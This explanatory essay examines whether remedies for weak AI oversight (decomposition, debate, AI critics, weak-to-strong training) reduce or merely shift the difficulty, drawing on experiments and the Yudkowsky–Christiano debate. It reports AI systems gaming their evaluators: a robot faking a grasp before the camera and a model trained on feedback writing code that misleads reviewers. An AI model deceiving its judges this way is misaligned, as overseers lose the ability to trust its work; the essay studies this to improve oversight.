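# Do remedies for weak AI oversight only move the difficulty, or can they reduce it?

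## The oversight problem and the remedies proposed for it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully assess. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced the term for cases where a person has time to properly evaluate only a few of a system's actions, so training must otherwise rely on an easily obtained but imperfect substitute for that person's judgement. Later writers extended the term to systems that outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, where extra time alone may not help. In what follows, the judge is the person or weaker AI model whose verdict decides whether an AI's work is accepted or rewarded. The capability gap is how much better the overseen model is at the task than the judge.

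Both versions of the problem are now practical ones. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They expect the volume of output to overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does. They also know of no documented case in which a leading developer uses the remedies described below in production, so most of the evidence comes from theory and experiments. As for difficulty, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that an AI's advantage over people may come less from computation than from knowing facts about the world that people have not learned. A judge can check a long calculation step by step, but has to rely on outside evidence or trust to accept an unfamiliar fact.

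### What training on approval rewards

Developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described the basic method. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score behaviour so that the scores predict the person's choices. If the clips score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). The agent then learns to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

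The loop records only which clip the person picked, not whether the behaviour was good. Its designers allowed for carelessness by assuming that one answer in ten is a random guess. They did not correct for mistakes that judges make in the same direction every time, and the reward model learns those as if they were preferences. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, includes an early case. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

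Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to write programs and asked students with programming experience to judge them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. In a pilot, they had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Training raised the students' approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the programs were correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write less readable programs that passed the students' tests but were still partly wrong. The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because the students had little time and the model was far weaker than current ones. But the mechanism requires only a judge with predictable blind spots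 and training that rewards approval.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, conclude that optimising for approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the model does not intend to deceive.

### A report that no single reader can check

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI model how many hospital admissions a stricter limit on fine-particle air pollution would prevent each year. The AI returns a 120-page report with the answer 4,200. To reach that number, it linked ten years of hospital records to readings from air-quality stations, wrote several thousand lines of code, fitted dozens of statistical models and chose among them, drew on 300 earlier studies, and combined all of this into a forecast. An epidemiologist can assess the choice of statistical model but not the code,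 a programmer can follow the code but doesn't know which patients the analysis should leave out, and neither has time to read 300 studies.

Suppose one piece of code counts every transfer between two hospitals as a new admission, which pushes the answer up. Nothing in the text looks odd. The report rests on 2,000 separate steps, and only this one is wrong. A judge who has time to check 100 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. To have a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 1,900 steps.

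Expert readers do better than random sampling, but not by enough to be reassuring. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials of peer review in which reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little. If the ministry's readers miss the transfer error, the ministry gets one bad number, but if a developer uses those readers' verdicts to train the next model, the developer also rewards the error and whatever made the report persuasive.

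### Four remedies

**Decomposition** means splitting a question into sub-questions whose answers together settle it, until each is small enough for the judge to decide directly. Such sub-questions might be whether this code counts each hospital stay once, whether this study supports the figure attributed to it, and whether the parts add up to 4,200. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person splits the question, copies of the current model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it better at helping with harder questions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to evaluation, in a method called recursive reward modelling. A helper model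 first learns narrower jobs, such as checking whether experiments were done correctly, and then helps a person judge a whole research paper.

**Debate** has two models argue opposing sides before a judge and rewards each only for winning. One defends the figure of 4,200, and the other attacks the code that links the records. They narrow their dispute to a question the judge can settle by looking, such as whether two rows in a table describe the same hospital stay, without reading the rest of the report. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Later formal work has supported this claim only under certain conditions.

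Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and takes the judge's questions, with no opponent. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that people who ask a chatbot to defend its own answer are already in the judge's position. In many experiments, however, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. If debate outperforms this kind of consultancy, then opposition helps when the judge doesn't know whether the advocate is honest. Because that result doesn't show that debate works better than simply reading the answer, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also compares debate with judges who see only the answer.

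**AI critics** look for faults in another model's answer and report them to the judge, who decides whether each fault is real. A critic might report that a block of the ministry's code counts transfers twice, and the judge would check that block. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues built an early version for summaries of short texts by training a model on critiques written by people.

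**Weak-to-strong training** leaves the judge's ability unchanged. A weaker model labels many research reports as sound or unsound, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model may already have a good internal representation of what makes an analysis sound. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) hoped that the labels would lead it to use that representation instead of copying the weaker model's mistakes.

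### Checking against producing

Decomposition, debate and critics all depend on checking work being easier than producing it. In 2018, Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed this for "many tasks" and cited complexity theory in support. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every junction exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the everyday example of a buyer who can tell which phone suits them without being able to build one.

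Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. A bare yes or no gives a judge nothing to inspect, and the answer 4,200 on its own is about as hard to check as to compute. The 2018 proposal was to demand an explanation with the answer, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce, so the ministry should want the code and the tables as well as the number.

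Confirming an error is also easier than showing that there are none. Once somebody has named the faulty line, confirming the transfer error takes minutes, but certifying that the report contains no such error means going through all 2,000 steps. Saunders and colleagues similarly noted that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Debate and critics use a model to find errors and a judge to confirm them, so they need a model that searches well and reports what it finds. Some errors are omissions, which leave no faulty line to point to. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI reviewer missed were all deletions.

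Whether checking research is easier than doing it is in dispute. Leike claims in his talk that it is, both for academic work generally and for AI alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues single out tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically, such as deciding how much an experiment reveals about a system nobody can test directly. One question of this kind in the ministry's report is whether effects measured near city air-quality stations also hold in the countryside, which the code cannot settle. The peer-review trials do not resolve the dispute, because a reviewer can miss most of the planted errors and still have had an easier job than the researcher.

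Weak-to-strong training is the odd one out. Its labels have to track soundness to some degree, but Burns and colleagues contrast it directly with methods that exploit easy checking. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The researchers found roughly this share when they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, across a range of language tasks. An extra training term that favours confident predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest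 to training on human feedback. The researchers warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, so human mistakes may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4. The measure also requires correct answers, which nobody has for the ministry's report.

### Training a model or ruling on one report

A developer can use any of the first three remedies to produce a training signal, and a reader can use the same remedy to decide whether to accept one output, but the two uses have different requirements. In training, the judge's effort benefits every later use of the model. Irving and colleagues drop the debate after training, so users receive only the answer. The judge's occasional random errors do limited damage in training because they tend to average out over many examples, but a consistent blind spot does a great deal of damage because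 training steers the model towards it. Weak-to-strong training is useful only for producing a different model, and does not help the ministry decide whether to accept the report it already has.

Errors can't average out over a single report, so what matters is the chance that the judge's verdict on it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues analyse this case with a protocol in which the judge questions the model step by step, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, the protocol can cap the probability of accepting one. But each further check also makes it more likely that a true claim is rejected, because the judge may make a mistake. A judge who carries out 99 in 100 checks correctly has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 checks on a sound report without a mistake. More checking is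 therefore not always safer for the user, who may end up throwing away good work.

Each remedy relieves the judge of some work but adds a new requirement. Somebody has to divide the ministry's question well and put the answers back together. The opponent in a debate has to be able to find the transfer error, and a judge with a critic has to tell real faults from spurious ones. Trusting a model trained on weak labels requires some reason to believe that it learned soundness and not the labeller's habits. A sceptic would say that the remedies only shift the burden of evaluation, since each new requirement is the old problem in another place. A defender would answer that a new requirement can be easier to meet than the one it replaces, so the total difficulty can fall.

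## What it would mean for the difficulty to be conserved

The sceptic's slogan is like a conservation law in which the total difficulty stays the same. Physicists can test the conservation of energy because they can express heat, motion and height in a single unit. Oversight has no such unit, so testing the slogan requires a list of the places where difficulty can occur and a way to tell when the total has gone down.

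Difficulty can sit in at least five places:

- The judge's time: the hours that a person or weaker model spends reading, testing and deciding.
- The judge's skill: what the judge has to know or be able to do. Extra hours are of little use to an epidemiologist who cannot read code.
- The AI side's computation: the work of opponents, critics and helpers, and any extra work that goes into writing an answer in a form that is easy to check.
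- Assumptions about the models' motives, such as that a critic reports the faults it finds.
- Restrictions on which tasks qualify. A remedy may work only on questions that divide cleanly, or only where a computer can check the answer.

Suppose each check of a step in the ministry's air-pollution report takes 15 minutes. The 1,900 checks needed for a 95% chance of finding the transfer error then take 475 hours. If a critic flags 40 suspicious steps, checking those takes ten hours. The ministry has to pay for the critic's computation, and that cost is easy to compare with the 465 hours saved. It also has to assume that the critic flagged every fault it noticed, and nobody can convert that assumption into hours to make the same comparison.

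There are still two ways to show that the total difficulty has fallen. The difficulty may shrink in one place without growing anywhere else, and then it doesn't matter how we weigh difficulty in one place against difficulty in another. Or it may grow elsewhere, but by so little that people who weigh the two very differently would all accept the trade.

### Three readings of the slogan

On the strong reading, the total difficulty never falls, because any remedy that reduces it in one place adds at least as much elsewhere. This is a claim about every remedy and every task, so one clear counterexample would refute it.

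The middle reading is that every remedy brings a new bottleneck, which may be smaller than the old one. This leaves open how much smaller it is and on which tasks, which is what a developer most wants to know. Those answers require measurement or proof for each remedy separately.

The weak reading of "conserved" is that some part of the judge's work can never be removed. Showing this takes a proof, such as the one theorists have given for a lower bound on human checking in debate. A string of failed remedies is not enough, because the next one might succeed. Even with a proof, the remaining work could take anywhere from a minute to a year.

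A sceptic who lists a remedy's new requirements has given evidence for the middle reading, but the list alone doesn't show how large they are. Some changes do only move the difficulty. Irving gives an example in a comment on which tasks suit debate. The conditions include stability, meaning that small errors in a few sub-answers don't change the overall answer, and a first debater who knows how to answer claims about the task correctly. Without the condition on the debater's knowledge, anyone could achieve stability by rewriting a problem in an algebraic form that always contains plenty of independent evidence. But the debater might then be unable to answer questions about the rewritten problem, so the difficulty would have moved from the task to the debater.

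### Yudkowsky's objection to amplification

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that aligning powerful AI is extremely hard, made a detailed version of the sceptic's case in March 2018. He was criticising iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme for dividing hard questions among copies of a model. In the version they discussed, each model imitates a person who thinks about a problem for at most a day. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answer to one objection tended to strengthen another. He could not see any "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works".

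Three of the variables, with the trouble he saw on each side, were these:

| Variable | If the developer sets it high | If the developer sets it low |
|---|---|---|
| How closely models imitate people | Only a dangerously capable AI can do it | The imitation may lose the person's good intentions |
| How long each imitated person works | There are too few examples to train on | A day may be too short to grasp a difficult idea |
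| How many different models check one another | A million models cost about a million times as much | There may be no honest model among them |

The first row matters most to the argument. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Running the program shows that it solves the cube, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this worry, because it would have only the properties that the person has. But an AI capable of exact imitation would be so powerful that developers would need a way to trust it before using it to build trustworthy systems. A weaker AI could produce a looser imitation, but then nobody would know which of the person's qualities it had kept.

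Suppose, for illustration, that good intentions survive only if the imitation is at least 95% faithful, and that any AI that can imitate with more than 90% fidelity is too dangerous to use. A developer could then meet either requirement but not both. This conflict would not show that the difficulty is conserved, because a remedy could halve the total difficulty and still fail if the remaining half were more than anyone could manage.

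Yudkowsky also doubted that a system inherits the good intentions of its parts. If many good people each do one small step of a computation and nobody sees the whole, their good intentions cannot shape a result that none of them understands. He asked how workers who each start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus.

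Christiano replied that he was not relying on good parts to make a good whole. In his view, misaligned behaviour results from specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak models free of those pressures, combine them in ways that added ability but not the pressures, and repeat. As for the workers and their algebra, he thought they really disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking, and he wanted to settle that with experiments on simple tasks.

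He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He proposed instead a more capable overseer with some insight into the weaker model's reasoning, and a search for situations in which the model would behave badly. Both were unsolved problems. He wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if somebody convinced him that either was impossible.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed widely about how much human data one of Christiano's earlier ideas would need. The idea was to train a million different predictors of human behaviour and remove the dishonest ones by comparing their predictions with what real people did. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each a full day of somebody's thinking, and perhaps that many for every bad predictor. Christiano's best guess was a fixed number of samples per bad predictor, under plausible assumptions. He agreed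 that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and thought that even a tenfold one almost certainly would be. By then he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors and put more hope in verifying models and looking inside them.

Christiano accepted most of these difficulties as real, but his impression was that Yudkowsky thought them about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and he did not see why. The exchange supports the middle reading, since both men agreed that amplification brings serious new problems. It does not establish the strong reading, because neither had measured the new problems against the original one. Yudkowsky called it "a large and unusual accomplishment" to make headway on any one difficulty, even with an idea that implies other difficulties.

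### Small steps and the problem of the first judge

Some of the disagreement is about how large the capability gap needs to be. In a 2017 Facebook exchange, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people who face an arbitrarily powerful and opaque AI will lose, but he argued that developers never need to face one without help. Before they try to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199, so the gap between their best aligned AI and the one they are training stays small. Alignment would be an "inductive invariant", a property present at the start and preserved by every step.

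Shlegeris, guessing at Yudkowsky's reply, questioned both the first case and the inductive step of the argument. He suggested that a learner able to produce any aligned AI, even a weak one, might already be powerful enough to develop goals of its own, and that a long chain of imitations would probably be uncompetitive, so somebody else would build the powerful system directly. Christiano answered that the first case was a system less capable than a person and similar to those already in use, so critics should be able to name something such systems could not do. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go as a series of ever stronger players imitating one another.

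Yudkowsky replied in 2018 that the rules of Go settle who has won each game, and that this outside check keeps the program aimed at winning. Without a score, there would be no way to tell whether players that only imitated one another were improving. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that ability can grow through small steps, but much weaker evidence about whether good judgement survives those steps where nobody can score the results.

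The same issue came up in an online discussion of Google DeepMind's safety plan. The plan relies on amplified oversight, which means using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, such as through debate. A critic objected that this assumes developers can already make a judge or debater seek the truth, which is a large part of what alignment has to achieve. A co-author replied that debate assumes no such goal in the debaters. It sets up a game that honest players can win, and the theorems about it assume that the debaters are capable, not that they mean well. The co-author conceded that many of these theorems show only that honesty is always a winning move, not that it is the only one. Training may also produce behaviour that the theory does not predict.

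But the judge has to want the truth. Both sides thought it reasonable to assume this of a person, but the critic called it a wild assumption about an AI. DeepMind suggests using the previous, already aligned generation of AI to judge the next. The critic expected each generation to be at best as well aligned as the one before, and probably worse. The author thought alignment could worsen but could also improve, because a more capable model is better at finding inputs on which models misbehave, and developers can train the next generation on those inputs.

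Whether flaws accumulate depends on how many inherited flaws each generation removes. In a toy calculation where each generation introduces five new flaws, the total settles at ten if each generation also removes half of those it inherits, but rises by five every generation if none are removed. Neither side had figures for the real rates. Debate replaces an assumption about the debaters' motives with one about their ability, which developers can at least test, but it still relies on the assumption about the judge's motives.

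Yudkowsky and his critics have still not reached agreement. In August 2026 he debated Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people. The two men showed how much they disagreed by how high they held a hand, and Irving indicated high disagreement.

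According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. One can believe, as he does, that a remedy reduces the difficulty now but will not be enough later.

### Oversight as a matter of degree

Yudkowsky's objections mostly concern AI whose work people could never understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) considers a different case more central, in which an AI takes too many actions for people to have time to understand them all, though they could eventually understand any one of them. The example in the discussion below the essay is an AI that fixes a bug and submits the new code for review. The reviewers need to know how good the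 fix is and whether it introduces a security hole, but they don't need to know the best possible fix.

For any amount of human time, there is a best quality of oversight that a developer can get. Plotted against time, these values form a Pareto frontier, a curve on which a developer can improve quality only by using more time. Shlegeris sees the point of scalable oversight as pushing that curve outwards, so that an hour of a reviewer's time produces a better verdict.

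Suppose a developer has 10,000 hours of expert time to oversee 100,000 actions. That is six minutes per action, so reviewers will usually miss a fault that takes an hour to find. If a critic cuts that hour to five minutes, they can catch it. Oversight is then much better, even though what the reviewers could understand in principle hasn't changed.

The budget per action can also change. Shlegeris points out that if more capable models learn from fewer examples, developers may do best to buy fewer, more careful verdicts. With 1,000 actions to judge instead of 100,000, the same experts would have ten hours for each. Speed matters separately from cost, because an agent that must wait for a review before acting works less efficiently, and late verdicts make it harder to train a model while it works.

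This way of counting makes the sceptic's claim measurable, but it can also make a remedy look better than it is. Shlegeris measures difficulty in human time, so any procedure that shifts work from people to machines looks like a gain unless one also counts the computation and the new assumptions. He also grants that some actions are so subtle that assessing one would take more effort than the whole project, and for those it makes no practical difference whether the assessment is impossible or just too laborious. He expected this to be rare with early transformative models, because he thought they would not be much smarter than people. A commenter who had worked on debate agreed with the quantitative account but pointed to obfuscated arguments, in which even an honest expert cannot find the faulty step, as a case where the difficulty is not only a matter of quantity.

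### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one minute per line, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would take a person about 160 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

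They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, as KIberblick reports in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). The formal statement has to be the right one, the code has to compile, it has to prove that statement and not a similar one, and the proof has to be valid.

Computers did nearly all of the work on the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and another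 took three minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The faster run used about three and a half hours of computation across all its threads.

People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Written out, it is short:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Judging this line takes some expertise. For example, a reader has to know that the zeta function has no finite value at 1, whereas a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so it makes sense to exclude that point. But experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge could not have shaped it to fit his argument.

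People also have to trust the checkers. An error in one program could let a false proof through, so it matters that several independent ones agreed. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that the usual set theory is sound. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. Interpreting the results still took some judgement, because two checkers had problems that did not indicate an error in the proof. Five of the 175,187 modules hit one checker's default step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it, and an older version of another checker could not check the file because it did not support one of the constructions in it.

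The judges needed a day of shared effort instead of something like a lifetime or two of reading. They also needed less skill, since nobody had to follow the argument, which according to KIberblick nobody yet understood. The checking relied on almost no assumptions about motives. The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so even malicious code in the original could not have interfered. Sutherland used an AI tool, Claude Code, to run the checks, but he published the files and instructions, so nobody has to trust him or the tool.

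A sceptic can point out that some of the work increased, because the AI had to write out every step in a form that a computer could check, and people had spent years building Lean and Mathlib. This work counts, but the work of building the tools is spread across every proof that uses them. If building the tools takes F hours, and checking one proof takes c hours with them and r hours by hand, the tools make up for the time spent building them after F / (r − c) proofs. The figure of 160 years also somewhat overstates the saving, because mathematicians would ordinarily work from a shorter proof written for human readers. Even so, a sceptic can maintain that the total difficulty did not fall only by giving the AI's computation enough weight to cancel everything the judges saved. If defenders of a conservation law can choose that weight after seeing the result, no result could count against the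 law.

So the strong reading is false as a general law. The middle reading still holds, because the formal statement and the checkers are new things to get right, though they are far smaller than the proof. The example also fits the weak reading, because no checker can determine what people meant to ask.

### Tasks without a formal checker

Much of the difficulty in this example is in the restriction on which tasks qualify. The method requires a formal statement of the question, which may not exist even in mathematics. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of seven famous problems, marks its entries for the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete and "not a valid target". A computer could perfectly check a proof of either entry without the original problem being solved.

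A proof also has an advantage over most of the work that AI does, because only its validity matters. The Rubik's Cube program in Yudkowsky's example can solve the cube and also do harm, so a certificate that it solves the cube is not enough. The same is true of a plan or software that acts in the world. Somebody would have to list everything it must not do, and a checker cannot detect a danger they left out.

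For parts of the ministry's report, a programmer could still state formally that the code must count each hospital stay once, and a computer could check a proof that it does. The epidemiologist would then read a ten-line definition of a hospital stay instead of several thousand lines of code. If that definition treated a transfer as a new stay, the proof would be valid but the code would still contain the original error. The difficulty would have moved to the definition, but a careful reader is much more likely to notice the mistake there than in the code.

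There is no such statement about whether effects measured near city air-quality stations also hold in the countryside. The answer depends on how people live there and what they breathe, and the ministry has to judge evidence that may be thin or misleading. A formal proof could show only that the forecast follows from an assumption about the countryside, and someone would still have to decide whether to believe that assumption.

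## Breaking a task into parts

Suppose an epidemiologist at the ministry wants to check the figure of 4,200 with an AI model's help, without reading the report. She splits the question into three. How many hospital admissions a year could air pollution affect? By what percentage do they fall when the concentration of fine particles drops by one unit? By how many units would the stricter limit lower that concentration? Three copies of the model answer 140,000, 1% and three, and she multiplies the numbers to get 4,200. If she doubts the 140,000, another copy can split that question again, and so on down to a leaf, a sub-question as small as whether two rows in a table describe the same hospital stay.

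The epidemiologist never has to understand the whole analysis, but her three questions have to cover everything that matters, each answer has to make sense to someone who sees only that part, and she has to combine the answers correctly. Suppose the 1% comes from studies of emergency admissions, but the 140,000 also includes 50,000 planned operations. Someone who checked only one part would find its number correct and miss the mismatch. The right calculation is 90,000 × 1% × 3, which gives 2,700.

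### Amplify, distil, repeat

In iterated amplification, a person and several copies of a model work in this way to produce training data. Christiano and colleagues describe four processes that run side by side:

1. A person answers a question by putting sub-questions to copies of the current model, one after another, and the system records every choice the person makes.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing sub-questions and in combining the answers.
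3. The imitator takes the person's place and, with copies of the main model, answers many more questions.
4. The main model trains on those questions and final answers, and so learns to give the answer directly.

The teamwork that produces the answers is called amplification, and the last step is usually called distillation. At first the main model answers at random, so the team can answer only what the person could answer alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can use it to answer parts of slightly harder questions, and the model then learns to answer those questions too. If every question splits into ten, three levels of splitting produce 1,000 questions at the bottom level. No round of training has to work through all of them, because by the time the team takes on a question that large, the model can already answer the ten first-level questions directly.

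The 2018 experiments used five artificial problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. Twenty repetitions are the same as ten followed by ten more, so the question splits easily. A short program did the splitting in place of a person. The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. To learn how to split questions, it called on the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. As the researchers pointed out, these results don't show whether people can split the questions they care about in practice. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a right answer on one level requires several right answers on the level below.

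### The arithmetic of many parts

Suppose a conclusion needs all n of its parts to be right, and each part has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that every part is right is (1 − e)ⁿ:

| Error rate per part | 100 parts | 1,000 parts | 10,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

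With 1,000 parts, an error rate of one in a thousand leaves about a 37% chance that the whole is right, and a rate of one in ten thousand raises it to about 90%. For 95% confidence that all 2,000 steps of the ministry's report are right, the error rate would have to be about one in 40,000. The judge no longer has to understand the whole, but the work on the parts has to be almost perfect, so a sceptic can fairly say that the difficulty has only moved.

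How heavy the new burden is depends on why the errors occur. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a language model answers each small step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ).

If a model is wrong one time in ten, requiring the winning answer to lead by five votes cuts the error rate to about one in 59,000, so all of 1,000 parts come out right about 98% of the time. For a million parts, a lead of eight gives nearly the same chance that all are right. The average number of votes per part rises only from about six to ten, although there are a thousand times as many parts. If errors are random, near-perfect reliability takes few votes per part, and the defender can claim a clear net gain.

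The calculation assumes that votes are independent. If the model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten on one part, voting makes that answer almost certain to win. A panel of people has the same weakness. If hospital clerks generally think of a transfer as a new admission, asking ten of them instead of one will only make the ministry more confident in the wrong count. So voting reduces random error but not systematic human error. An alternative to voting is a stable decomposition, which tolerates a few small errors, but not every question has one.

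### Judges who see only one part

The research organisation Ought (2020) ran the first sizeable test of factored cognition with human judges. Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve hard problems through many small, separate pieces of work. An expert read a film review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotations. A second expert picked quotations that counted against the claim. Other participants then each judged one step of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. A claim passed only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

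The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument also included subclaims. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for each after seeing the data. With one other reasonable setting, accuracy on the fullest arguments fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the data were not enough to tell whether adding subclaims had helped.

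The mistakes are more informative than the averages. At one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to their real age were scattered through the review, but the opposing expert could reply only with short quotations, without explaining them. Ought proposed lifting that restriction and making the steps simpler. Simpler steps would mean larger trees, with more steps that can go wrong, so they help only if the error rate per step falls faster than the number of steps grows.

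The following year, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied decomposition to entire novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of ten to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained the model on both.

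Reading and summarising a whole book took a person about 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. The method saved time because people labelled only a sample of the parts and the model generalised from them. Reading and summarising one passage took about six and a half minutes, so a person who did all 200 passages would need almost 22 hours, longer than the undivided job. Labels from only the first branch of the task tree worked about as well as labels from the whole tree. A ministry with a single report to judge can't count on this saving, since the faulty step may be one that nobody sampled.

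Wu and colleagues had people read 40 new books and rate the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, a mark that human summaries sometimes received, but on average the model did much worse than people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any level below, because mistakes built up. During training, people had compared each summary only with the text directly beneath it, so they treated any mistake in that text as fact. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The passage alone doesn't make this clear, and the model reported a marriage proposal.

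Some of these problems arose because the model could take in only about 1,500 words at once. Current models can read a whole novel. But a person who checks the summary against only that one passage still has no more context than the model had, and could easily approve the marriage proposal. The researchers suggested letting people consult the original book wherever a lower summary was confusing or contradictory. This would catch more mistakes, but it would also use up some of the time saved.

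### When the model does the splitting

In more recent experiments, an AI model splits the question, answers most of the parts itself and sends the doubtful ones to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on questions where GPT-5-mini was least sure of its answer. The model split each question into about nine parts and passed a fifth of them to people recruited online. It then combined all the answers into a final one.

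Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that call for a web search, by 18 on difficult academic questions and by 25 on questions about long texts. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The whole test had only 122 questions from eight sources, so each of these figures is rough. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about human oversight, because the model did nearly all of that work itself and sent people only 0.5% of the parts.

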